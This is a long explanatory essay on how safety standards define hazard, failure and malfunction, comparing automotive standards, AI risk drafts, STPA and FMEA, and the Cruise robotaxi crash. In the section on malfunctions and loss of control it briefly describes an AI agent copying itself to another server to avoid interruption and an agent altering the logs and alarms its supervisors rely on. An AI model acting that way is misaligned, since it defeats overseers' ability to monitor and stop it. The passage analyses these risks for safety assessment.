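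The two cars are still assessed by different measures. The broken chip gets an ASIL. For the shadow, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and tests the car against it. Comparing an ASIL with a number of incidents per hour doesn't directly show which problem is more dangerous to the driver behind.

A manufacturer that works only to ISO 26262 can pass its audit without listing the shadow as a hazard. ISO 21448 covers the robotaxi that blocks a fire engine slightly better than ISO 26262 does. Under ISO 21448, engineers can list the blockage if they decide that stopping there is hazardous behaviour, but the standard doesn't define that term, so an auditor would find it hard to insist that they list it.

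The restriction goes back to the first edition of ISO 26262. Its scope, which BSI reproduces, excluded the normal performance of systems and gave adaptive cruise control as an example. The restriction will probably survive the current revision. The draft of Part 5, which covers hardware, went to ballot on 14 October 2026, and its scope is also limited to malfunctioning behaviour. However, the definition of a hazard is in the vocabulary part, which was still a working draft in March.

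### The word in AI safety

AI researchers use "hazard" for several things that neither vehicle standard would include, and the OECD defines "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An invented case illustrates the differences. A man asks a chatbot for a program that locks other people's computers until they pay. The chatbot writes one that works, and he uses it against a hospital.

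MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that sends chatbots many prompts and counts the unacceptable answers. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. The chatbot's program would belong under non-violent crimes.

A hazard in this sense is a type of content. The nearest equivalent in the car standards is hazardous behaviour, because the benchmark records what the system did but not why. A tester needs only the prompt and the answer, so hazards are easy to count, but the tester can't record the situation. An answer counts the same whether a novelist or a criminal receives it, and the benchmark has no equivalent of the car standards' exposure or controllability.

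The categories also leave out harm that involves no objectionable text. For example, a recruitment program that ranks women ten places too low produces only a list of names, and an AI agent can delete the wrong patient records without producing any text.

CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, prEN 18228, instead separates hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. Clause 6.2.4 covers identifying the first three. Annex A gives examples of hazards with their scenarios, situations and harms, and Annex B covers how the four are related. Both annexes are informative.

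For the hospital case, an assessor might fill in the chain as follows:

- hazard: the model can write working malicious code
- risk scenario: a user asks for such a program and releases it
- hazardous situation: the program reaches a hospital with poorly protected computers
- harm: patients suffer because their treatment stops.

An auditor can ask about each link in a chain like this. If a provider only copied AILuminate's twelve categories into its risk file, it would have a list of items labelled hazards, but no scenarios or situations to go with them.

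The companion draft, prEN 18286, puts no condition on a hazard's cause. An assessor using it can list a broken part, a misread picture and a malicious request as hazards, as long as each could lead to something that counts as harm.

The medical device standard ISO 14971 also distinguishes hazards from hazardous situations. Manufacturers often struggle to decide which category a concrete case belongs to, according to *hazard and hazardous situation* by Johner Institute, a consultancy. The standard gives incorrect information, in a manual or on a display, as an example of a hazard. Johner Institute finds that this often causes confusion, because wrong information can't injure anyone directly. A wrong blood value, for example, harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it.

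Most of what AI systems produce is information, so providers who follow prEN 18228 will face this problem constantly. The term "risk scenario", which Guide 51 doesn't have, may help because it lets them describe the steps between a wrong output and an injury. Violations of fundamental rights pose the opposite problem. If an employee secretly reads a patient's file, the event is already the harm, so there is little to describe between the hazard and the harm.

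A wide definition also makes it harder to know when a hazard list is complete, which is the best argument for ISO 26262's narrow one. An emergency brake can malfunction in only a few ways, and engineers can check them with a fixed checklist: no braking, too little, too much, or at the wrong time. An auditor who knows the method can spot a missing entry. No comparable checklist exists for every potential source of harm in a general-purpose chatbot. The auditor can check that the provider looked for hazards and can point out any omission she thinks of, but she can't show that the list is complete.

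Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make the search more systematic. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use, estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents by following chains of events. Engineers can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like this, and that an AI system can go wrong in ways that no diagram of its parts would show, so they start from what the system can do.

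PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the project's website, has four top-level categories: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" (the tools, access and other means by which the system interacts with the world) and the areas of life affected by harm. Lower-level entries include deductive reasoning, persistence of intent and multilinguality (the ability to use several languages).

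With this taxonomy, an assessor could list the chatbot's knowledge of software engineering as a hazard before the man had typed anything. ISO 26262 would exclude it because nothing is malfunctioning, and AILuminate would cover only the finished answer. It does fit Guide 51, because a model's skill at writing malicious code, like petrol in a can, is a potential source of harm before anyone uses it.

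Most of these capabilities are also the reason people use the product. Multilinguality, for example, would appear in the file of nearly every modern chatbot, so an auditor would learn little from seeing it there. Wisakanto and colleagues address this by having assessors trace the pathways from a capability to its effects on society and back, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands. The capability is then only the starting point, and a pathway that leads to no serious harm gets a low estimate.

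The taxonomy published so far in PRA for AI lists places to look for hazards. Examples of individual hazards, the lowest of its five levels, are planned but not yet published. PRA for AI describes this level as "potential harms or vulnerabilities", so "hazard" covers both the source of a loss and the loss itself. An assessor using this description could list "weak access controls" and "loss of privacy" as two hazards, whereas prEN 18228 would treat them as the start and end of a single causal chain.

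## When a system counts as having failed

Under ISO 26262, a danger counts as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour causes it, so engineers using the standard have to decide when a system has malfunctioned. Other functional safety standards use the word "failure" in much the same way. Applying either word means comparing what a system does with what it is supposed to do. A kettle that stops heating at 80 degrees has failed if its maker promised boiling water, but it is working correctly if the maker sells it for green tea.

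### Fault, error and failure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put fault, error and failure in a causal order. A fault, such as a broken part or a design mistake, produces an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system. If nothing corrects the error, it can lead to a failure, in which the system departs from its "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior".

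In a car with automatic braking, for example, a memory cell might get stuck, so that the car records the distance to an obstacle as 80 metres instead of 8 and doesn't brake. The stuck cell is the fault, the wrong distance is the error, and the car not braking is the failure. Checking the distance against a second sensor could keep the error from becoming a failure.

Some standards use the words in a different order. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary in which an error can also be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the form an error takes in the software. If a programmer confuses feet with metres, the confusion is the error, the wrong line of code is the fault, and the car's late braking is the failure. When two engineers each report "one error",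 one may therefore mean a programmer's mistake and the other an incorrect value in the software of a moving car.

Failures also differ in their causes. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or radiation disturbs it. Its timing is unpredictable, but tests on many parts give an average rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and it goes away only when somebody changes one of these. The programmer's confusion causes a systematic failure, so every car with that software brakes late in the same conditions, and fitting an identical new computer wouldn't help. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety originally focused on random hardware failures and shifted towards systematic ones as software took over more safety functions.

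In ISO 26262, "malfunctioning behaviour" includes failures and unintended behaviour, such as braking on a clear road. The standard defines both relative to the design intent.

| Term | Example in a car | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| fault | a memory cell sticks | how a sound cell works |
| error | the distance reads 80 metres instead of 8 | the true distance |
| failure | the car doesn't brake | what the braking function has to do |
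| random hardware failure | a worn-out chip stops the braking function | what the braking function has to do |
| systematic failure | every car with the same software brakes late | what the braking function has to do |
| malfunctioning behaviour | the car brakes on a clear road | the design intent |

The comparison becomes difficult when nobody has written the expectation down. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition allows for unwritten expectations with the words "implicitly expected". JTC 21's quality management draft dropped "generally implied" from its definition of a requirement and does not allow for them.

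### A detector that meets its target

Conventional software starts from a specification of what the program must do, and testers check the program against it. In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. TR 5469 describes functions built this way as "less specification-driven", and its list of problems with verification and validation begins with the "non-existence of an a priori specification".

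IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, points out that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. A developer who needs a certificate therefore can't show compliance in the usual way and needs a different safety argument.

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, so developers often specify a success rate instead. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer requires a detector to recognise pedestrians in 99% of the camera frames in which they appear. The detector achieves 99.5% in tests, but on the road it misses a man in a bulky carnival costume, and the car hits him. The detector has still met its requirement, because the target allows it to miss pedestrians in 1% of frames.

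The average doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If they were independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of missing the same pedestrian in three successive frames would be 0.005³, or 1 in 8 million. But the detector might instead always recognise people in ordinary clothes and never recognise the one pedestrian in 200 who wears something unusual. If everyone appears in the same number of frames, the score is still 99.5%, but the probability of three misses in a row is 1 in 200, which is 40,000 times as high. The detector would also keep missing that pedestrian in every later frame until the car hit them.

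Whether the detector failed depends on the definition. Khlaaf's source defines failure as losing the ability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits. The detector stayed within its limits, so by that definition it didn't fail. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's definition it did, because people expect a pedestrian detector to notice a man standing in the road. Under ISO 26262, the answer depends on how the engineers worded the design intent. The miss was unintended behaviour if the intent was to detect pedestrians, but not if it was to detect them in 99% of frames.

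The case meets every part of the definition of a systematic failure except that nothing has failed. The costume is a definite cause, it has the same effect every time, and only a change to the design or training will remove the problem. ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a "functional insufficiency", a term that doesn't require a failure.

The manufacturer could write a better requirement, such as that the detector must recognise every pedestrian at least once in any half-second. The costume case would then breach the requirement. But testers would find the breach before the accident only if they had thought to test with costumes, and a team that had thought of costumes would probably have put them in the training data already.

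### How ISO/PAS 8800 treats AI errors

"Error" is a more useful word than "failure" here. IEC 61508 defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. Because the definition includes "true", it applies even without a specification. The detector reported an empty road while a man was standing on it, so its output was an error whatever the target rate was. Engineers can count such errors by comparing the detector's output with human-labelled images.

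ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) includes a model that traces errors in AI systems from cause to effect, divides their root causes into classes, and classifies the errors by their impact on safety. Classifying errors by impact corrects a weakness of plain accuracy scores, which count missing a pedestrian behind a fence the same as missing one in the car's path, though only the second error is likely to kill someone.

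The document also has a procedure for analysing a dataset's safety. An engineer investigating the costume case might find no fault in the code but discover that the training pictures came from a city without a carnival.

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the division between the older vehicle standards, so a damaged chip in the detector falls under the part based on ISO 26262, and the costume problem falls under the part based on ISO 21448. The causal model is meant to explain what causes functional insufficiencies like the costume problem. The document also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 doesn't cover, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

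It doesn't provide a fixed standard of correctness. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project derives its own safety requirements for the AI and builds its own argument that the result is safe, so the manufacturer still chooses what the detector has to achieve. An assessor who knows about the 40,000-fold difference can at least ask why the argument relies on an average per frame.

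### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that failure is the wrong place to start, because many accidents happen when components that all meet their specifications interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures, as opposed to component failures. Their long list of disasters that were system failures or a mixture of both kinds includes Three Mile Island, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The 737 MAX crashes were a mixture, because a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

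Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, shown here for the car with the pedestrian detector:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as driving towards a person without slowing down.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The braking software commands the brakes and gets information from the detector. The engineers who set the software's thresholds, and the accident reports they receive, belong in the drawing too.
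3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, too early or too late, or it might stop too soon or last too long.
4. They look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command, and write constraints to prevent them.

Suppose the braking software ignores any object that the detector hasn't recognised in three successive frames, so that the car won't brake for shadows. A woman is walking under a large umbrella, and the detector misses her in every third frame. The software restarts its count each time, so the car doesn't brake. Her missed frames are too few to pull the detector's average below 99%, and the software does what its designers specified. An analyst who asks why the braking command might be missing can find this scenario without having to decide whether anything failed.

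The best-known failure-based method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the individual parts of a system or process. Analysts list what each component or step has to do, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

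An FMEA of the car would probably list "detector misses a pedestrian", but it might not connect this with the three-frame rule, because FMEA considers one cause at a time. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this limitation in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*.

### What happens when analysts try both

There is little experimental evidence for the common view that STPA finds everything the older, reliability-based methods find, and more. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) repeats this view, saying that STPA is often considered a superset of those methods.

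Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. They had two hours per analysis to write a common list of safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows:

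| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but they mean less than they seem to. The three shares add up to 100%, as they would if the total was the three lists added together. If so, each share measures the length of a list, and a requirement that all three methods found would count three times. The STPA lists were about 36% longer than the FMEA lists but took 23% more time, so the STPA groups listed only about 10% more requirements per minute. However, the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with more time.

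Other features of the experiment favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by Leveson's own classification of control flaws. They also counted only software requirements, whereas FMEA was developed for hardware. The 21 students who took part produced only nine lists.

Sulaman and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They carried out an FMEA of a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react, and found that the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. This was a qualitative case study without a control group, but the analysts' use of the word "failure" makes it informative. They followed a version of FMEA for software, which recognises that software often behaves incorrectly rather than stopping. Their causes of failure included errors at the interfaces between components, timing problems and security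 breaches. With such a broad idea of failure, it isn't surprising that FMEA found many of the things that STPA is supposed to be good at finding.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison of FMEA and STPA on an AI system. The researchers applied both methods to a text-to-image program, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished program. FMEA produced 47 failure modes (22, 14 and 11 by stage), and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9).

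The lists also overlapped in content. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA added problems between people, such as the possibility that the team responsible for ethical guidelines might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The FMEA of the training data started only from the six filtering steps, so a late message between teams did not fit naturally into any of its rows.

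The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The same lead author carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas could pass from one method to the other. Rismani and colleagues describe the work as illustrative and several of the lists as non-exhaustive. The number of entries may reflect how long the lead author kept working.

Changing what the control structure includes can matter as much as changing the method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with an extended version that also models how the machine-learning parts are developed and how they work internally. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version found, but the extended version was more complex and took longer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. Its control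 structure included the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards it found included unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. A conventional analysis would have missed both because it would have looked at the aircraft or infusion pump that the tool was examining, not at the tool itself.

None of these studies shows that vocabulary alone changes what analysts find, because the experiments changed the definition of the problem, the diagram, the questions and the training all at once when they compared STPA with FMEA. A cleaner test would give two groups the same FMEA form, but define failure for one group as a breach of the specification and for the other as any behaviour that could contribute to harm. Until somebody runs that test, the best evidence is indirect. The two methods gave similar results when the FMEA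 analysts understood failure broadly, and FMEA missed the communication problems when its rows had no place to record them.

### Why engineers still count failures

Bloomfield and Rushby accept Leveson's point about interactions and recommend research into new methods of hazard analysis for AI. But they concentrate on component failures, because AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure themselves. For example, a better pedestrian detector would have saved both the man in the costume and the woman with the umbrella.

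Their other reason is that strong assurance requires engineers to show that failures causing a harm of a given severity happen no more often than some limit, such as once in a million demands. Engineers can only count failures if they agree on what one is. STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a manager with 47 unsafe control actions and a small budget has to find some other way to rank them. FMEA ranks failures crudely, by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detection. Scores of 10, 1 and 5 give 50, and so do 2, 5 and 5, but most people would rather have the second problem.

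A definition of failure also affects how engineers build the system. Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler, conventionally engineered "guards" to watch over AI components and step in when something goes wrong. For this to work, the safety requirements must define unacceptable behaviour precisely enough for a guard to detect it.

Khlaaf objects that FMEA and fault trees were built around random failures with measurable rates, and so suit worn-out parts better than learned behaviour. The costume example supports this, because treating the misses as random made the danger look 40,000 times smaller than it was. But the example counts more against the assumption of independence than against listing the ways a detector can go wrong.

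A company can use both methods. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) discusses combining them for automatic emergency braking. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with STPA, because the relations between teams and components are often harder to change later than the components. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 contains a worked example of STPA, so a car manufacturer can use STPA and keep the ISO vocabulary.

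### The AI Act's "safety component"

The words "failure" and "malfunctioning" also help determine which AI systems EU law treats as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act defined a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property. An AI system intended as a safety component of certain regulated products is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The Act defined neither "failure" nor "malfunctioning". The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, so a provider should check the current wording before relying on either part of the definition.

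For most dangerous components, the missing definitions make little difference. Software that plans routes for driverless trucks in a warehouse, for example, might work exactly as specified and still send the trucks through a crowded corridor when the shift changes. Nothing has failed in that case, but the software still meets the definition, which requires only that a failure would endanger people. With heavy trucks, it obviously could.

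The definition is less suited to a component that is dangerous only when it is working. Suppose an AI system sets the speed of a packing line so high that workers injure their wrists. If the system breaks down, the line stops and their wrists recover. The system has no safety function and its failure endangers nobody, so it isn't a safety component under the 2024 wording. It might count as high-risk for another reason, for example if it also monitors individual workers, but not because of the wrist injuries.

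In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the Act's approach more broadly, arguing that product safety standards concentrate on technical measures, while most AI risks come from how technology, people and organisations interact. On this view, standards can help but will never be enough. On the packing line, for example, the injuries come from the combination of the speed, the workers' wrists and a manager's targets.

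### "Malfunctions" and loss of control

Dobbe was responding mainly to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier, in January 2025. The report divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The malfunctions were reliability problems, bias and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

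This use of "malfunction" is much wider than the one in functional safety. A chatbot that invents a medicine dose has malfunctioned in almost any sense. A recruitment program that learned from past decisions to mark down women may be reproducing its training data faithfully and meeting its accuracy target. An AI agent that copies itself to another server so that nobody can interrupt its task may be pursuing exactly the objective its training rewarded. An engineer would find no broken part in the last two cases. They are malfunctions only by comparison with what the developers wanted, which is close to "design intent" in ISO 26262.

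Intent, however, is a weak reference point for safety. Khlaaf argues that alignment, or making an AI system follow human values and goals, is a kind of system requirement because it describes what people want from the system. A safety analysis also has to cover the harm that could follow if the system does what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* includes some of this harm, such as harm in the labour market, under systemic risks.

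One of Dobbe's two main objections to the report's treatment of malfunctions is that it equates safety with reliability. The report concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, a conclusion about a model. Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. For example, an accurate face recognition system can help a government persecute a minority, while an unreliable weather model can be part of a safe flight because real-time measurements correct its forecasts and pilots are trained for sudden changes.

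Dobbe's other objection is to the report's description of malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm" that can arise even when users mean no harm. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. Once developers know that chatbots invent medicine doses, they can foresee the next invented dose, even if it surprises the patient. Calling the harm unintended could then shift responsibility to users, who cannot prevent it. This may be unfair to the report, which probably mentioned users' intentions only to separate malfunctions from malicious use. But whatever the report meant, developers can foresee a known malfunction, so it belongs in the risk file among the problems the provider has to deal with.

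Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical uses need simpler, more specialised systems. The argument supports a narrower claim, that nobody can call a model safe without knowing where and how people will use it. The weather example even suggests that a general-purpose model with many faults could be acceptable inside a well-designed system.

Loss of control is the hardest case for that optimistic reading. A bad forecast can't switch off the pilot's instruments, so the rest of the aircraft remains a dependable safeguard. But an AI agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to alter the logs and alarms that its supervisors rely on. STPA can represent this danger as a controller whose feedback passes through the system it is supposed to control. In an FMEA, analysts who scored the agent and the alarm on separate rows could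 rate an undetected failure as very unlikely because they treated the two failures as independent, the same assumption that made the detector's three misses in a row look like a one-in-8-million event.

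## Harm from a system that works as designed

ISO 21448 covers the danger a car can pose to people even when nothing in it is broken. ISO issued a provisional version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The full standard covers every level of driving automation and adds a clause on monitoring cars after they go on sale.

Its introduction gives examples of dangers that involve no fault. A function may perceive its surroundings incorrectly, cope badly with unusual sensor input or weather, or make decisions that people don't expect. These problems are especially relevant to machine learning. ISO 26262 has no term for them, because in these cases the design intent isn't good enough.

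### Weaknesses and their triggers

ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, a car may get too close to the one ahead if the specification for its cruise control doesn't fully define the following distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a computer's speed.

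A weakness does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, the circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour. When the pedestrian detector missed a man in a carnival costume, the costume was the triggering condition and the detector's poor recognition of unusual clothing was the performance insufficiency. The target of detecting pedestrians in 99% of frames was arguably an insufficiency of specification too, since it permitted the misses.

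The idea of a trigger gives engineers a second starting point. They can collect awkward circumstances, such as low sun, wet tarmac or a mirror on the back of a lorry, and test the car in them before they know which weakness each one will expose. Under ISO 26262, they start from the ways a function can malfunction, which makes a circumstance like the lorry's mirror hard to find.

Some of the definitions are less helpful. A functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by definition, so engineers can only call a weakness a "potential" insufficiency until someone has shown that it leads to such behaviour. An auditor therefore has to ask for the list of potential insufficiencies, which clause 7 covers. The standard also defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, given the limits of the technology. A developer could therefore describe a known weakness as intended,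 although it would still count as a functional insufficiency if it led to hazardous behaviour.

### Four groups of scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | the engineers know the car copes | the engineers know the car behaves dangerously |
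| **Unknown** | nobody has thought of it, but the car would cope | nobody has thought of it, and the car would endanger someone |

Development is supposed to shrink both hazardous groups. Engineers look for unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and long drives. When they find a hazardous one, they can improve the system, restrict the function (switching it off in heavy rain, for example) or hand control to a driver. They then retest the scenario to check that the car handles it.

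Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing the group of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. Nobody can count these scenarios, so the evidence has to be indirect. A manufacturer might set a validation target, such as an endurance run of a stated number of hours without any hazardous behaviour.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports on the crash with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote about the company's dealings with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two reports' timelines.

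The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
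| −0.25 | the software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | the Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | the car stops |
| 1.83 | the car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | the car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The second movement was a deliberate design feature. After a collision, the software worked out which side of the car was hit and chose a response. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it could move the car to the outermost lane after a side collision. This movement was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces risk when a trip can't continue. Koopman points out that the name doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

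The software classified this impact as a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a check for failures. Her body held back a rear wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state", which Cruise had defined as the presence of one or more failures. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

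### Malfunction, performance limit or gap in the specification

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. But five weeks earlier, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) had described a "defect" in the collision detection software and estimated that all 950 units had it. NHTSA also referred to a software defect.

The documents don't contradict each other, because software can have a defect without having a fault. A fault is a departure from what the engineers specified, while a defect in American recall law can be any design feature that poses an unreasonable risk.

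Whether the crash counts as a malfunction under ISO 26262 depends on how broadly one reads the design intent. The recall report states that pulling over was "not the desired post-collision response". The car malfunctioned if Cruise intended it to stay put after running someone over, but not if Cruise intended it to pull over whenever the software detected a side impact.

ISO 21448 describes the crash better. In its terms, the collision system's inability to locate a person lying close to the car was a performance insufficiency, and the thrown pedestrian was the triggering condition. The rule that let the car move again after hitting a person, based on one estimate of the point of impact, was an insufficiency of specification. The standard also covers map information when it affects safety. The case fits the standard's definition of a "multiple-point" weakness well, since such a weakness leads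 to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other elements.

Correcting any one of the three problems would have prevented the dragging, but the corrections differ in how many other accidents they would prevent:

- A correct map would help only where that map was wrong.
- Better sensing would help whenever the sensors had a view of the person.
- A rule against moving until someone had located the person would help even when the sensors saw nothing.

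The dragging therefore resulted mainly from a gap in the specification, which a performance limit and a map error exposed. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Even a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. However, a stopped car can hold up a fire engine, and Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets influenced the design.

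Each label would have sent Cruise's engineers to look at different things:

| Label | What the company would examine |
|---|---|
| malfunction | maintenance records, hardware logs, and whether the code matched its specification |
| performance limit | what the sensors can see beside and under the car, and how tracking works after an impact |
| gap in the specification | why the car may move after hitting a person, who approved that rule, and which other "safe" manoeuvres rely on a single estimate |

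Exponent reviewed 19 work orders for signs of a malfunction, including one for recalibrating a camera on the morning of the crash, and none pointed to a contributing fault. Cruise's recall report lists the cause of the defect as "not reported" and the remedy as an update to the collision detection system. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with that update. The report doesn't show whether Cruise changed the rule or only the estimate it used.

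Before the impact, the software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the car's own path, but not whether they might hit each other. The car also accelerated by about 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. Koopman points out that California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

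Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided contact if it had braked 0.78 seconds before the first impact, and the Nissan hit the pedestrian more than two seconds before that. This makes it hard to accept the suggestion in Exponent's summary that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

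### The limits of the design

To judge whether a specification is complete, an engineer needs to know which conditions it has to cover. In the standards, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate are its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at speeds up to 35 mph, in anything but heavy rain or snow. Only a level 5 car, which can drive anywhere, has no such limits.

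Safety claims usually apply only within a system's operational design domain (ODD). According to Koopman and Widen, this limit works when a person enforces it, as a pilot does by staying out of a storm. A driverless car must enforce the limit itself, by not starting a trip outside its ODD and by responding safely if conditions change on the way, for example when a downpour begins on a day with a sunny forecast. Otherwise its safety case may be sound but not apply to the conditions it is driving in.

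Lax enforcement of a system's operational design domain (ODD) already causes harm in cars that have drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a series of at least 14 collisions between cars using a driver-assistance system and emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of crashes rather than a single reproducible fault. In those crashes, the system did too little to keep drivers within its ODD and attentive to the road.

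Some limits are easy to detect, since a car can compare its position with a map or measure rain with a sensor. Detecting that something important is missing from the training data is much harder for a learned system. If the training pictures contain too few people in yellow, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and then nothing in its output shows that the car has left familiar conditions. The software may also treat the yellow tape around an accident as a harmless strip of plastic.

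The Cruise car was within its ODD's limits on place, time and speed. But ISO also counts a system's perception capabilities among the conditions of an ODD. If Cruise had specified that the car may move only while it can track everyone nearby, the car would have left its ODD when it lost track of the woman. That limit would have been useful because the software can detect that it has lost track of a person even when it can't determine what happened to them.

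The ODD also lets companies explain accidents away. After a crash, a company could add the circumstances to a list of exclusions and maintain that the car is safe within its ODD. Koopman and Widen's proposed definition of a safety case therefore leaves out the usual restriction to a given environment. The developer would have to argue that the car is acceptably safe wherever it ends up, even if all it can do outside its ODD is stop.

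### The heavy tail

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", according to Koopman. After a three-week review of driving data and simulations, the company later estimated that its collision software could cause another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

At that rate, a company that had driven five million miles, roughly Cruise's total, had a 5% to 39% chance of having already had such a crash. The crash was rare per mile, but it was not extraordinarily bad luck for a company that had driven that far.

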